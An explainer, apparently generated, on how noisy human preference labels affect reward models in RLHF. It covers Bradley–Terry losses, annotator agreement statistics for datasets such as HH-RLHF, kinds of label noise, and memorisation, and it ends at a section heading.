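# Learning from Noisy Human Preference Labels: Agreement and Disagreement Between Two Networks

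## How does a model learn from pairwise human judgements?

Preference learning is a way to train AI systems on people's choices. A person sees two answers from a language model, or two short clips of a robot at work, and says which is better. A network learns from thousands of these choices to predict what people prefer, and developers then use its predictions to train the language model or the robot. For chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

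People's choices between paired answers contain errors. Two people who look at the same pair often disagree, and a hurried person can pick an answer they would reject on a second look. A network trained on these choices learns the errors too. Researchers in image classification had the same problem with mislabelled photographs. Between 2017 and 2020, they developed methods that train two networks at once and use the networks' errors, agreement or disagreement to decide which labels to learn from. Whether these methods also work for human preferences depends on what a preference label is and how a network uses it.

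### Why people compare rather than score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher reward, a number that measures how well it did. A video game supplies that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg, where nobody knows how to compute the reward from the robot's sensors. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but they can't watch and grade the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that reinforcement learning needs.

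Christiano and colleagues showed people less than 1% of a model's practice, in pairs of clips, and asked them to compare the two clips in each pair. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

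Studies outside reinforcement learning also support pairwise comparison, with some qualifications. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), crowd workers judged ten popular paintings in three ways: by comparing them two at a time, by giving each any positive whole number, and by giving each one to five stars. When they then picked the resulting ranking that best matched their own taste, they chose the one from comparisons 243 times and the one from free numbers 98 times. Comparing every pair takes more judgements, though, since ten paintings make 45 pairs but need only ten scores. However, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found that a random selection of the pairs gave good labels, and that the number needed grew only a little faster than the number of items.

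A comparison also doesn't show how good either item is. As *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out in a study of computer-generated gestures, the better of two poor items is still poor. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues for collecting both ratings and comparisons, because ratings give a rough picture quickly and cheaply, while comparisons distinguish between the best items.

Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), annotators often mark a five-point or eight-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength of the preference in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk. Training therefore normally gives a hesitant choice the same weight as an obvious one,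 which matters a lot when some of the choices are wrong.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, or two clips of behaviour, with a label showing which one a person preferred. The label is relative, so a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, if one is less wrong than the other.

According to Lambert, developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. They sample responses from it, collect labels on pairs of them, and train a reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. During reinforcement learning, the original language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes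 high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Training a robot uses the same components, but they run at the same time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy, which is the network that chooses the robot's actions, trained continuously. Software picked pairs of clips from this training, sent them to a person to compare, and refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, while the policy trained to maximise the updated reward. For the simulated robotics tasks, a human rater was asked to make 700 of these comparisons.

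In both versions, the labels affect the final system only through the reward model. The reward model scores many responses that no person compared, so it can repeat any error it learned from the labels across all those responses.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians applied to ranking sports teams:

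P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what a developer assumes by using the rule. Suppose every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the higher total. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The model therefore allows for some disagreement, with annotators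 splitting almost evenly when two responses are close in value and nearly all agreeing when the values are far apart.

Sun and colleagues also show how little evidence there is about any one response. A public ranking of 130 chatbots used more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, whereas a response in reward modelling typically appears in only one. If that comparison is labelled wrongly, there are no other votes on the response to correct it, so the reward model has to rely on what it learns from similar text.

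Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's prediction fits the label badly. Call the score of the response that the label names as preferred, minus the score of the other, the margin. The loss on one pair is then

loss = −log σ(margin)

with the natural logarithm. Take a pair in which A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the label says that the person preferred A, the margin is 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Now flip the label so that it names B. The scores haven't moved, but the margin is −1, the probability of the recorded choice is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31.

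The gap between the two losses always equals the score difference, which here is 1. With scores four points apart, the loss is 0.02 for the correct label and 4.02 for the flipped one. With scores a tenth of a point apart, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74. A high loss is therefore a reason to suspect a label only to the extent that the reward model already ranks the two responses correctly and by a clear margin.

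Christiano and colleagues adjusted the plain formula because it implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better. They thought that a person has some constant chance of pressing the wrong button, however easy the choice, and assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of those would be right by luck, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and the loss from a flipped label at about 3.

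Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software draws a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, computes the loss on it and adjusts the network's weights once. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, so 10,000 pairs in mini-batches of 100 give 100 adjustments per epoch. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train a reward model for a single epoch, because it starts to overfit when trained on the same pairs again. Training for one epoch limits any method that depends on how the loss on a particular pair changes between epochs.

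Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but each response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model.

### A reward model is a two-class classifier

Ordinary two-class classifiers also use the loss −log σ(margin). Here, the input is an ordered pair of responses, and the class is +1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is. The reward model predicts +1 if it scores the first response higher and −1 if it scores the second higher, and σ of the first score minus the second is the probability it gives to +1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression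 (the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) on reward differences.

Treating the problem this way loses little. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is enough for reinforcement learning to improve on the starting model, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. The two-network methods need only a loss for each example and a predicted class from each network. Two reward models that read the same pair each provide a loss and a predicted winner, and their predictions may differ. A procedure designed for mislabelled photographs can therefore, mathematically, be run on preference pairs.

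Swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the correct class and reverses the sign of the reward model's score difference. Photograph classification has no equivalent, because classes such as "cat" and "truck" have meanings of their own, whereas "first" and "second" only give the order of the responses. This makes wrong labels considerably simpler to describe.

### Kinds of label noise

The noise rate ε is the share of labels that are wrong. In preference data, a wrong label is flipped, meaning it names the worse member of the pair as preferred. This definition assumes that one member really is better, which is doubtful for questions of taste. On such questions, a sincere choice that most people don't share is an error only if the majority's choice is treated as correct.

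Two datasets with the same noise rate can still differ in where the errors fall. Take photographs in ten classes:

- Under symmetric noise every photograph has the same chance ε of carrying a wrong label, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine.
- Under pair noise, a form of asymmetric noise, the errors in each class all go to one particular other class, so that mislabelled trucks always become cars. (The "pair" here is a pair of classes and has nothing to do with preference pairs.)
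- Under instance-dependent noise the chance of an error varies with the example itself. A blurred truck at dusk gets the wrong label more often than a sharp one at noon.

Under both symmetric and pair noise, the probability that a photograph carries a given label depends only on its true class. A ten-by-ten table fully describes this kind of noise, with each entry giving the probability that a photograph of one class carries a given label. Each row sums to one, so only 90 of the 100 entries need to be estimated.

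For preference pairs, the table has two rows and two columns, with two free numbers, which are how often the label flips when the first response is better and how often it flips when the second is. These rates can differ, for example because annotators favour whichever response they read first. Nishimori and colleagues show that the two rates can be reduced to one. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but get half of the remaining 20% wrong. If we then swap the order of the responses in a random half of all pairs, and swap each label to match, the reward model's loss doesn't change, because the model scores each response separately. But each position now holds the better response half the time, so the noise is symmetric, with a single rate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Pair noise, a hard test for image classifiers, therefore has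 no separate counterpart in preference data.

The reduction requires the order of the responses to be unrelated to their content. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate lopsided errors with an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, but the example fits badly because the two models write differently, so a reward model can learn the favouritism from the text. The overall noise rate might be low even if every pair in which GPT-3 gave the better answer has a flipped label. This noise is instance-dependent, so no single ε describes it.

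People probably make many of their labelling errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, a study of robots that learn from noisy preferences, note that labels on two similar behaviours are unlikely to mean much. Yet in their main experiments they flipped each label with the same probability (20%, 30% or 40%). Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, did the same for language models at 20% and 40%, though they cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in public datasets are already corrupt. Random flips affect easy and hard pairs alike, and a competent reward model gives a flipped label on an easy pair a conspicuously high loss. When people mislabel a pair because the two responses are hard to tell apart, the scores are close, so the loss on a wrong label is barely higher than the loss on a right one, as with the scores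 a tenth of a point apart.

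## How often are human preference labels wrong, and in what ways?

Researchers can't look up the right answer to a preference question, so they usually estimate label errors by giving the same pair of responses to two people and counting how often they pick the same one. Two people who choose at random still agree half the time, so agreement is informative only when it is above 50%.

### Agreement in the early datasets

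For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Most pairs went to one labeller, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about as often (73%, give or take 4 points). The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. After they discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the disagreements probably arose because someone had missed a detail, although discussion can also lead people to give in.

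OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that hadn't taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, so misjudging one response can produce several wrong labels.

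The label-noise papers discussed here use Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, HH-RLHF, more than any other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn and continued with the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Workers judged their own conversations, so each pair has one label. Anthropic selected workers by how well they wrote and didn't filter them by the quality of their labels. When its researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a figure that later papers sometimes misquote as agreement among annotators. Anthropic also left out every choice that the worker had marked as the weakest preference, so the dataset is missing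 some of the closest comparisons.

### Agreement in newer datasets

Agreement depends partly on the question labellers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The students who labelled pairs for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgements and 86% of harmlessness judgements. They had first read a shared list of points to look for in each answer, which may have raised their agreement. An AI model had written some of the points. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 randomly chosen samples.

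Some recent datasets give each pair several labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five labels for each of 40,476 pairs, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The paper reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

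That figure isn't comparable with the percentages above, because the team had already removed much of the disagreement. Annotators answered on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three answers closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Suppose five people answer −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The team would keep 2, 2 and 3, so the statistics would leave out the two people who preferred the first response.

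The error rate also depends on how a dataset handles ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which two people with a relevant graduate degree and two crowdworkers label each pair. About 26% of those labels are ties, which *ResponseRank* discards. Without a tie option, the same people would have had to pick a side, and many of their picks would have been close to random.

People don't always agree with themselves, either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

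### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every annotator picks the worse response with probability e, whatever the pair and whatever the other annotator does. Two annotators agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². So their agreement A is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

and, if annotators are right more often than wrong,

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

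Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator errs on about 16% of pairs, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. If each pair has one label, the annotator error rate e is also the dataset's noise rate ε.

The formula assumes both annotators are equally reliable, which is doubtful for HH-RLHF, where one of them was a researcher. If the researchers never erred, crowdworkers would have to err on 37% of pairs to produce 63% agreement. If the researchers erred on 16% of pairs, crowdworkers would have to err on about 31%.

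A more serious problem is that some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose that 54% of pairs are toss-ups and that nobody errs on the other 46%. Annotators agree on all the easy pairs and on half the toss-ups, which makes 46% + 27% = 73%. This is the same agreement as before, but now 27% of the labels are wrong instead of 16%. In general,

A = 1 − 2ē(1 − ē) + 2 Var(e)

where ē is the average error rate and Var(e) is the variance of the error rate across pairs. Differences in difficulty raise agreement without making the labels any better, so the simple formula gives the lowest average error rate that fits the data. The highest is 1 − A, provided that people do no worse than chance on any pair.

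| Labels | Agreement | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, two labellers | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| InstructGPT, two training labellers | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 25% | 37% |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | 62% | 26% | 38% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 30% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 14% |

All these ranges assume that annotators err independently, and the HH-RLHF row also assumes that the crowdworkers were no more reliable than the researchers.

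By a rough check, the true error rate for the Reddit summaries is probably nearer 17% than 28%, assuming the labellers' errors were independent. Individual labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If everybody errs on 17% of pairs regardless of difficulty, a majority of three errs on about 8% and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If the pairs are a mixture of toss-ups and easy ones, extra votes don't help, and agreement should stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction. Moderate differences in difficulty also fit, since error rates of 10% on half the pairs and 25% on the other half, an average of 17.5%, reproduce both observed figures.

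### Why estimates for the same dataset differ

Since HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, later researchers have mostly used models to look for its errors. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the models' margins, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models tended to prefer the rejected response in those pairs even though they had trained on the labels. Zhang and colleagues, who study two-network training for language models, quote a figure of 20% to 30% for HH-RLHF, which appears to come from this result.

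A negative margin shows that a label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, but the label isn't always wrong. To check, the team had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. On the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16.4% of the time, so most of those labels are probably wrong. On pairs with margins near zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time, which is little better than chance. In the paper's example of such a pair, the user requests help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The 25% includes pairs like this if their average margin falls slightly below zero, as well as clear mistakes.

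The vote can also miss errors. If annotators regularly prefer a certain kind of bad answer, all ten models learn to prefer it too, and those labels get positive margins.

*RLTHF* (2025) found the same 25% for HH-RLHF, and 20% for the Reddit summaries, by counting the labels that a model rejected. The researchers then flipped all of those labels and used DPO to train language models on both versions of the data. Flipping the labels raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. The flips apparently corrected more labels than they spoiled, but some of the flipped labels may have been right.

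Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest noise rate, 38.97% for HH-RLHF, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training pairs, roughly half the number of samples, so they probably tested each response separately.

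Testing single responses would inflate the estimate because it treats every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad, when the person only said which was better. If both responses are poor, the preferred one looks mislabelled, and if both are good, the rejected one does, even though the person may have chosen correctly. Pan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They found noise of only 1.4% to 6.1% in three datasets that rate each response on a scale, but 47.77% in SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. Their figure for HH-RLHF is therefore poor evidence that 39% of its pairs have flipped labels.

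*Elephant in the Room* (2024) counts a different kind of defect. It removed 3,604 of 76,256 HH-RLHF training pairs (4.7%) because they were empty, repetitive, toxic or vague. In one of them, the preferred response tells the user, "I think you need to get a new mom." A pair like this is bad training data even if the rejected response was worse and the label is therefore correct.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) looked for existing label noise by flipping labels at random in several preference datasets and training reward models on the results. As the share of flipped labels rose, models trained on HH-RLHF drifted towards 50–50 predictions sooner than models trained on most of the other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may already have contained more wrong labels. They also found that its paired responses are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4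 labelled. Similar responses could make the predictions uncertain even if every label were correct.

The wider claim that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy has an even looser basis. Zhang and colleagues cite it for public datasets, and one of their sources is Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Only one entry in that paper's table of noise rates is for human labels, at 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test questions. The rest are error rates of AI judges and reward models. Gao and colleagues also define noise as disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice, so every disagreement counts as the crowdworker's error. If the experts erred as often as the workers, then under the simple agreement formula, 19% to 37% disagreement would mean error rates of 11% to 25%.

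A reasonable estimate is that about 25% of HH-RLHF labels conflict with the choice most people would make. Some of those labels are on pairs where the choice hardly matters, so the share of clear mistakes is probably lower.

### Which errors look like random flips?

Most experiments on noisy preferences flip labels at random, with the same probability for every pair. *ROPO* (2024) attributes noisy labels to annotators' cognitive biases but assumes random flips because that is the standard assumption. How well this assumption fits depends on why people choose the worse response.

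Slips fit it best. The wrong button presses that Christiano and colleagues allowed for can happen on any pair.

Inattention is similar, because a person who doesn't read the responses is wrong about half the time on every kind of pair. The errors do cluster by person, which matters when a few people produce most of the labels, as roughly 20 crowdworkers did at one stage of Anthropic's data collection. Developers can screen for inattention. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But screening can't catch every careless label if most people are careless some of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme and found a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad annotators. OpenAI's summarisation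 team likewise found that leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement didn't improve its reward model.

A habit of choosing whichever response comes first also has the same effect as randomly flipping labels, if the order is unrelated to the content. This habit doesn't seem to be common among human annotators. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses, didn't find it.

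Near-ties produce a different pattern of errors, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair (instance-dependent noise). Gao and colleagues simulate these errors with the Bradley–Terry rule after dividing the gap between the scores by a number γ, so a larger γ makes the annotator less reliable. With γ at 1, an annotator picks the worse response about 48% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and about 2% of the time when it is 4. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests that hesitation accompanies disagreement. Errors on near-ties fall on the pairs where a high loss is least useful for spotting a wrong label.

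Shared biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers regardless of quality, would differ most from random flipping. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, because they weren't expected to check facts thoroughly. Two annotators with the same bias make the same mistake on the same pair, so their agreement rises and the formula gives a lower error estimate. A reward model can also learn the bias from the text, because the wrong labels follow a rule. Annotators' standards can shift over time as well. OpenAI's summarisation team guarded against this by repeating one type of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

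Some disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. When Safe RLHF asked for one overall preference, each crowdworker had to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness, and two careful people can decide this differently.

Zhang and colleagues mention attacks that deliberately reverse preference labels. An attacker who reverses labels at random produces the noise that the experiments simulate, but one who reverses only the labels on a chosen topic gives the reward model a consistent false rule to learn.

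AI models now write many labels too, and their errors are often systematic. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, and the HelpSteer3 team notes that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to answer like it. In *TaP*, AI labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. This is only weak evidence that the AI labellers are more accurate, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Models can also influence human labels. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, reward models ranked the responses first and annotators used those rankings as initial guidance. If an annotator accepts a wrong ranking, the reward model's error enters the training data for the next reward model.

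## What do wrong labels do to a reward model or classifier?

Randomly flipped labels pull a reward model's margins towards zero and raise the number of labels it needs. These two harms would affect even a perfect learner. The network also memorises the flipped labels one by one if it trains for long enough, though this depends on the network too.

### Smaller margins

Suppose that annotators who never slip would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that each of their labels then flips with probability ε. A recorded label names A if the annotator chose A and the label didn't flip, which has probability p(1 − ε), or if the annotator chose B and the label did flip, which has probability (1 − p)ε. Together these make

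(1 − 2ε)p + ε

With enough data, a reward model learns the probability that the recorded label favours A, instead of p, the probability before any labels flip. If p is 0.9 and no labels flip, the ideal reward margin between A and B is 2.20, because σ(2.20) = 0.9. If 20% of labels flip, the recorded labels favour A only 74% of the time, and the ideal margin falls to 1.05.

| Share preferring A (p) | Ideal margin, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
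|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

While ε is below one half, the better response keeps the higher score. At one half, every margin is zero, and above it the order reverses. Nishimori and colleagues showed that a correct ranking is enough for reinforcement learning to improve on the starting model, so smaller margins alone need not ruin training.

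But flips compress large margins more than small ones. Without flips, the margin on the 99% pair is about 11 times the margin on the 60% pair. With 20% of the labels flipped, it is less than 6 times as large. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't restore the original ratio, so the reward model loses information about which responses are much worse and which are only slightly worse.

The compressed margins are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin that best fits each pair on its own is 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C, and 1.34 for A over C. But the first two margins add up to about 2.1, so no set of scores can match all three. The scores that fit best overall still rank A, B and C correctly if all three pairs appear equally often.

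Errors on near-ties are milder in this respect. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a larger γ divides all the ideal margins by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same.

Smaller margins also make wrong labels harder to find. On the 90% pair, the gap between the losses on a correct label and a flipped one shrinks from 2.20 to 0.32 when 40% of labels are flipped. A method that looks for high losses therefore separates wrong labels from correct ones less well when more labels are wrong.

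The network learns the correct ranking only if the noise rate ε is below one half on every kind of pair it can distinguish. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators always pick the longer one. The overall noise rate is only 20%, but every label is wrong when the shorter answer is better, so the reward model learns to rank those pairs backwards, even with more labels of the same kind.

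### More labels for the same accuracy

Count each label that names A as +1 and each label that names B as −1. Without flips, the average of many labels approaches 2p − 1. With flips, it approaches (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), so the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The random error in an average of n labels is about 1/√n on a close pair, with or without flips. To keep the signal equally clear, √n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of labels has to grow by

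1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This is about 2.8 times at 20% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

For example, if 60% of people prefer A in a pair, about 96 labels without flips put A's expected lead two standard errors above zero. With 20% of labels flipped, it takes about 274, and with 40% flipped, about 2,500. The increase is proportionally larger for one-sided pairs, because their clean labels nearly all agree. If 90% of people prefer A, flipping 20% of labels multiplies the number needed by about 6.

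By this rule, 100,000 pairs with 20% of labels flipped are equivalent to about 36,000 clean pairs, and with 40% flipped, to about 4,000. The rule is only approximate for a reward model, which has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

These figures show how much a method could gain by finding the wrong labels. At 40% noise, a perfect filter would leave 60,000 correct pairs, 15 times the 4,000 correct pairs that the noisy dataset is equivalent to. At 20% noise, it would leave 80,000, a little over twice the equivalent 36,000. Real filters make mistakes, and one that also discards difficult but correct pairs loses part of the gain.

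### Memorisation

The calculations so far assume that a network learns only the average pattern in its labels. A large network can also fit individual labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label with a random one in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their Inception network, which has about 1.6 million adjustable weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels. It scored 9.78% on new photographs, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

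The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their errors on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. A low loss on a training example at the end of training is therefore no evidence that its label is correct.

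Early in training, the loss is more informative. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks learned the common patterns first and the random labels later, probably because examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from random labels point in many directions and largely cancel out.

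*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when this happens in simple, fully connected networks. At epoch 5, the network predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels. Early in training, a wrong label has a high loss because the network predicts the correct one, and small-loss selection depends on this.

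Correctly labelled examples can also have high losses in this period, so difficult examples can be hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. When Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random starting weights, the networks misclassified many correctly labelled examples almost every time.

Wrong labels also do less harm when photographs are sorted into ten classes than they do in preference pairs. If 40% of the labels in a class are wrong and spread evenly, the right class still has 60% of the labels and each of the other nine has about 4%. With two classes, all the errors go to the same wrong answer, so the split is 60 to 40. The experiments with 80% corruption have no counterpart in preference data, because a model trained on two-class labels with 80% noise learns the reverse of the truth.

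### Do pretrained language models learn in the same order?

The networks in these experiments started from random weights and trained for dozens or hundreds of epochs, whereas most reward models start from a pretrained language model and train for one epoch. Evidence from language models mostly supports the same order for random errors, but not for the errors people make.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) tracked language models learning arithmetic from examples that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and only later memorised the wrong answers. By the end of training they reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly, so memorising errors doesn't always damage a model's ability to apply the general rule. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work by Tänzer and colleagues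 in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, went through a fitting phase and a settling phase before it memorised noisy labels.

However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order on arithmetic tasks, where the network at first fit wrong labels faster than correct ones. These experiments used full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole training set. Reward-model training uses mini-batches, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that the usual order depends on the training method.

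Real errors are a more serious exception. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated label errors with real ones from crowdworkers, automatic labelling and language models, in a task where models pick out names in text. Pretrained models memorised the simulated errors after a delay but began fitting the real ones immediately. Real errors probably follow patterns that a network can learn like any other, in which case they don't stand out early in training. Errors caused by preference annotators' shared biases, such as a liking for long answers, are likely to behave the same way.

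Training for a single epoch limits memorisation, because the network computes its loss on each pair before it has trained on that pair. At the start of the epoch, though, it hasn't learned the common pattern either, so its losses become informative only later in the epoch. A network can also see the same response several times in one epoch. In InstructGPT's rankings of nine responses, for example, each response appeared in eight pairs.

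Even several epochs may not be enough for a large reward model to memorise random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with eight billion weights on entirely random labels for five epochs, and its fit to those labels barely improved. This suggests that in short training runs, wrong labels do more harm by shrinking margins and increasing the amount of data needed than by being memorised. None of these studies tested this directly by tracking individual flipped labels through one epoch of reward-model training.

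Short of that, sentiment classification is a close comparison, since it also has two classes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained three pretrained models to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews after flipping some of the training labels. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
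| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Accuracy fell by less than 4 points at 20% label noise and by 9 to 37 points at 40%. The sample-size rule predicts this pattern, because a large dataset can lose most of its information before too little remains to train an accurate model. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Typing errors in 40% of the reviews barely affected accuracy, which suggests that wrong labels, rather than messy data in general, caused the drop.

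### Experiments with noisy preferences

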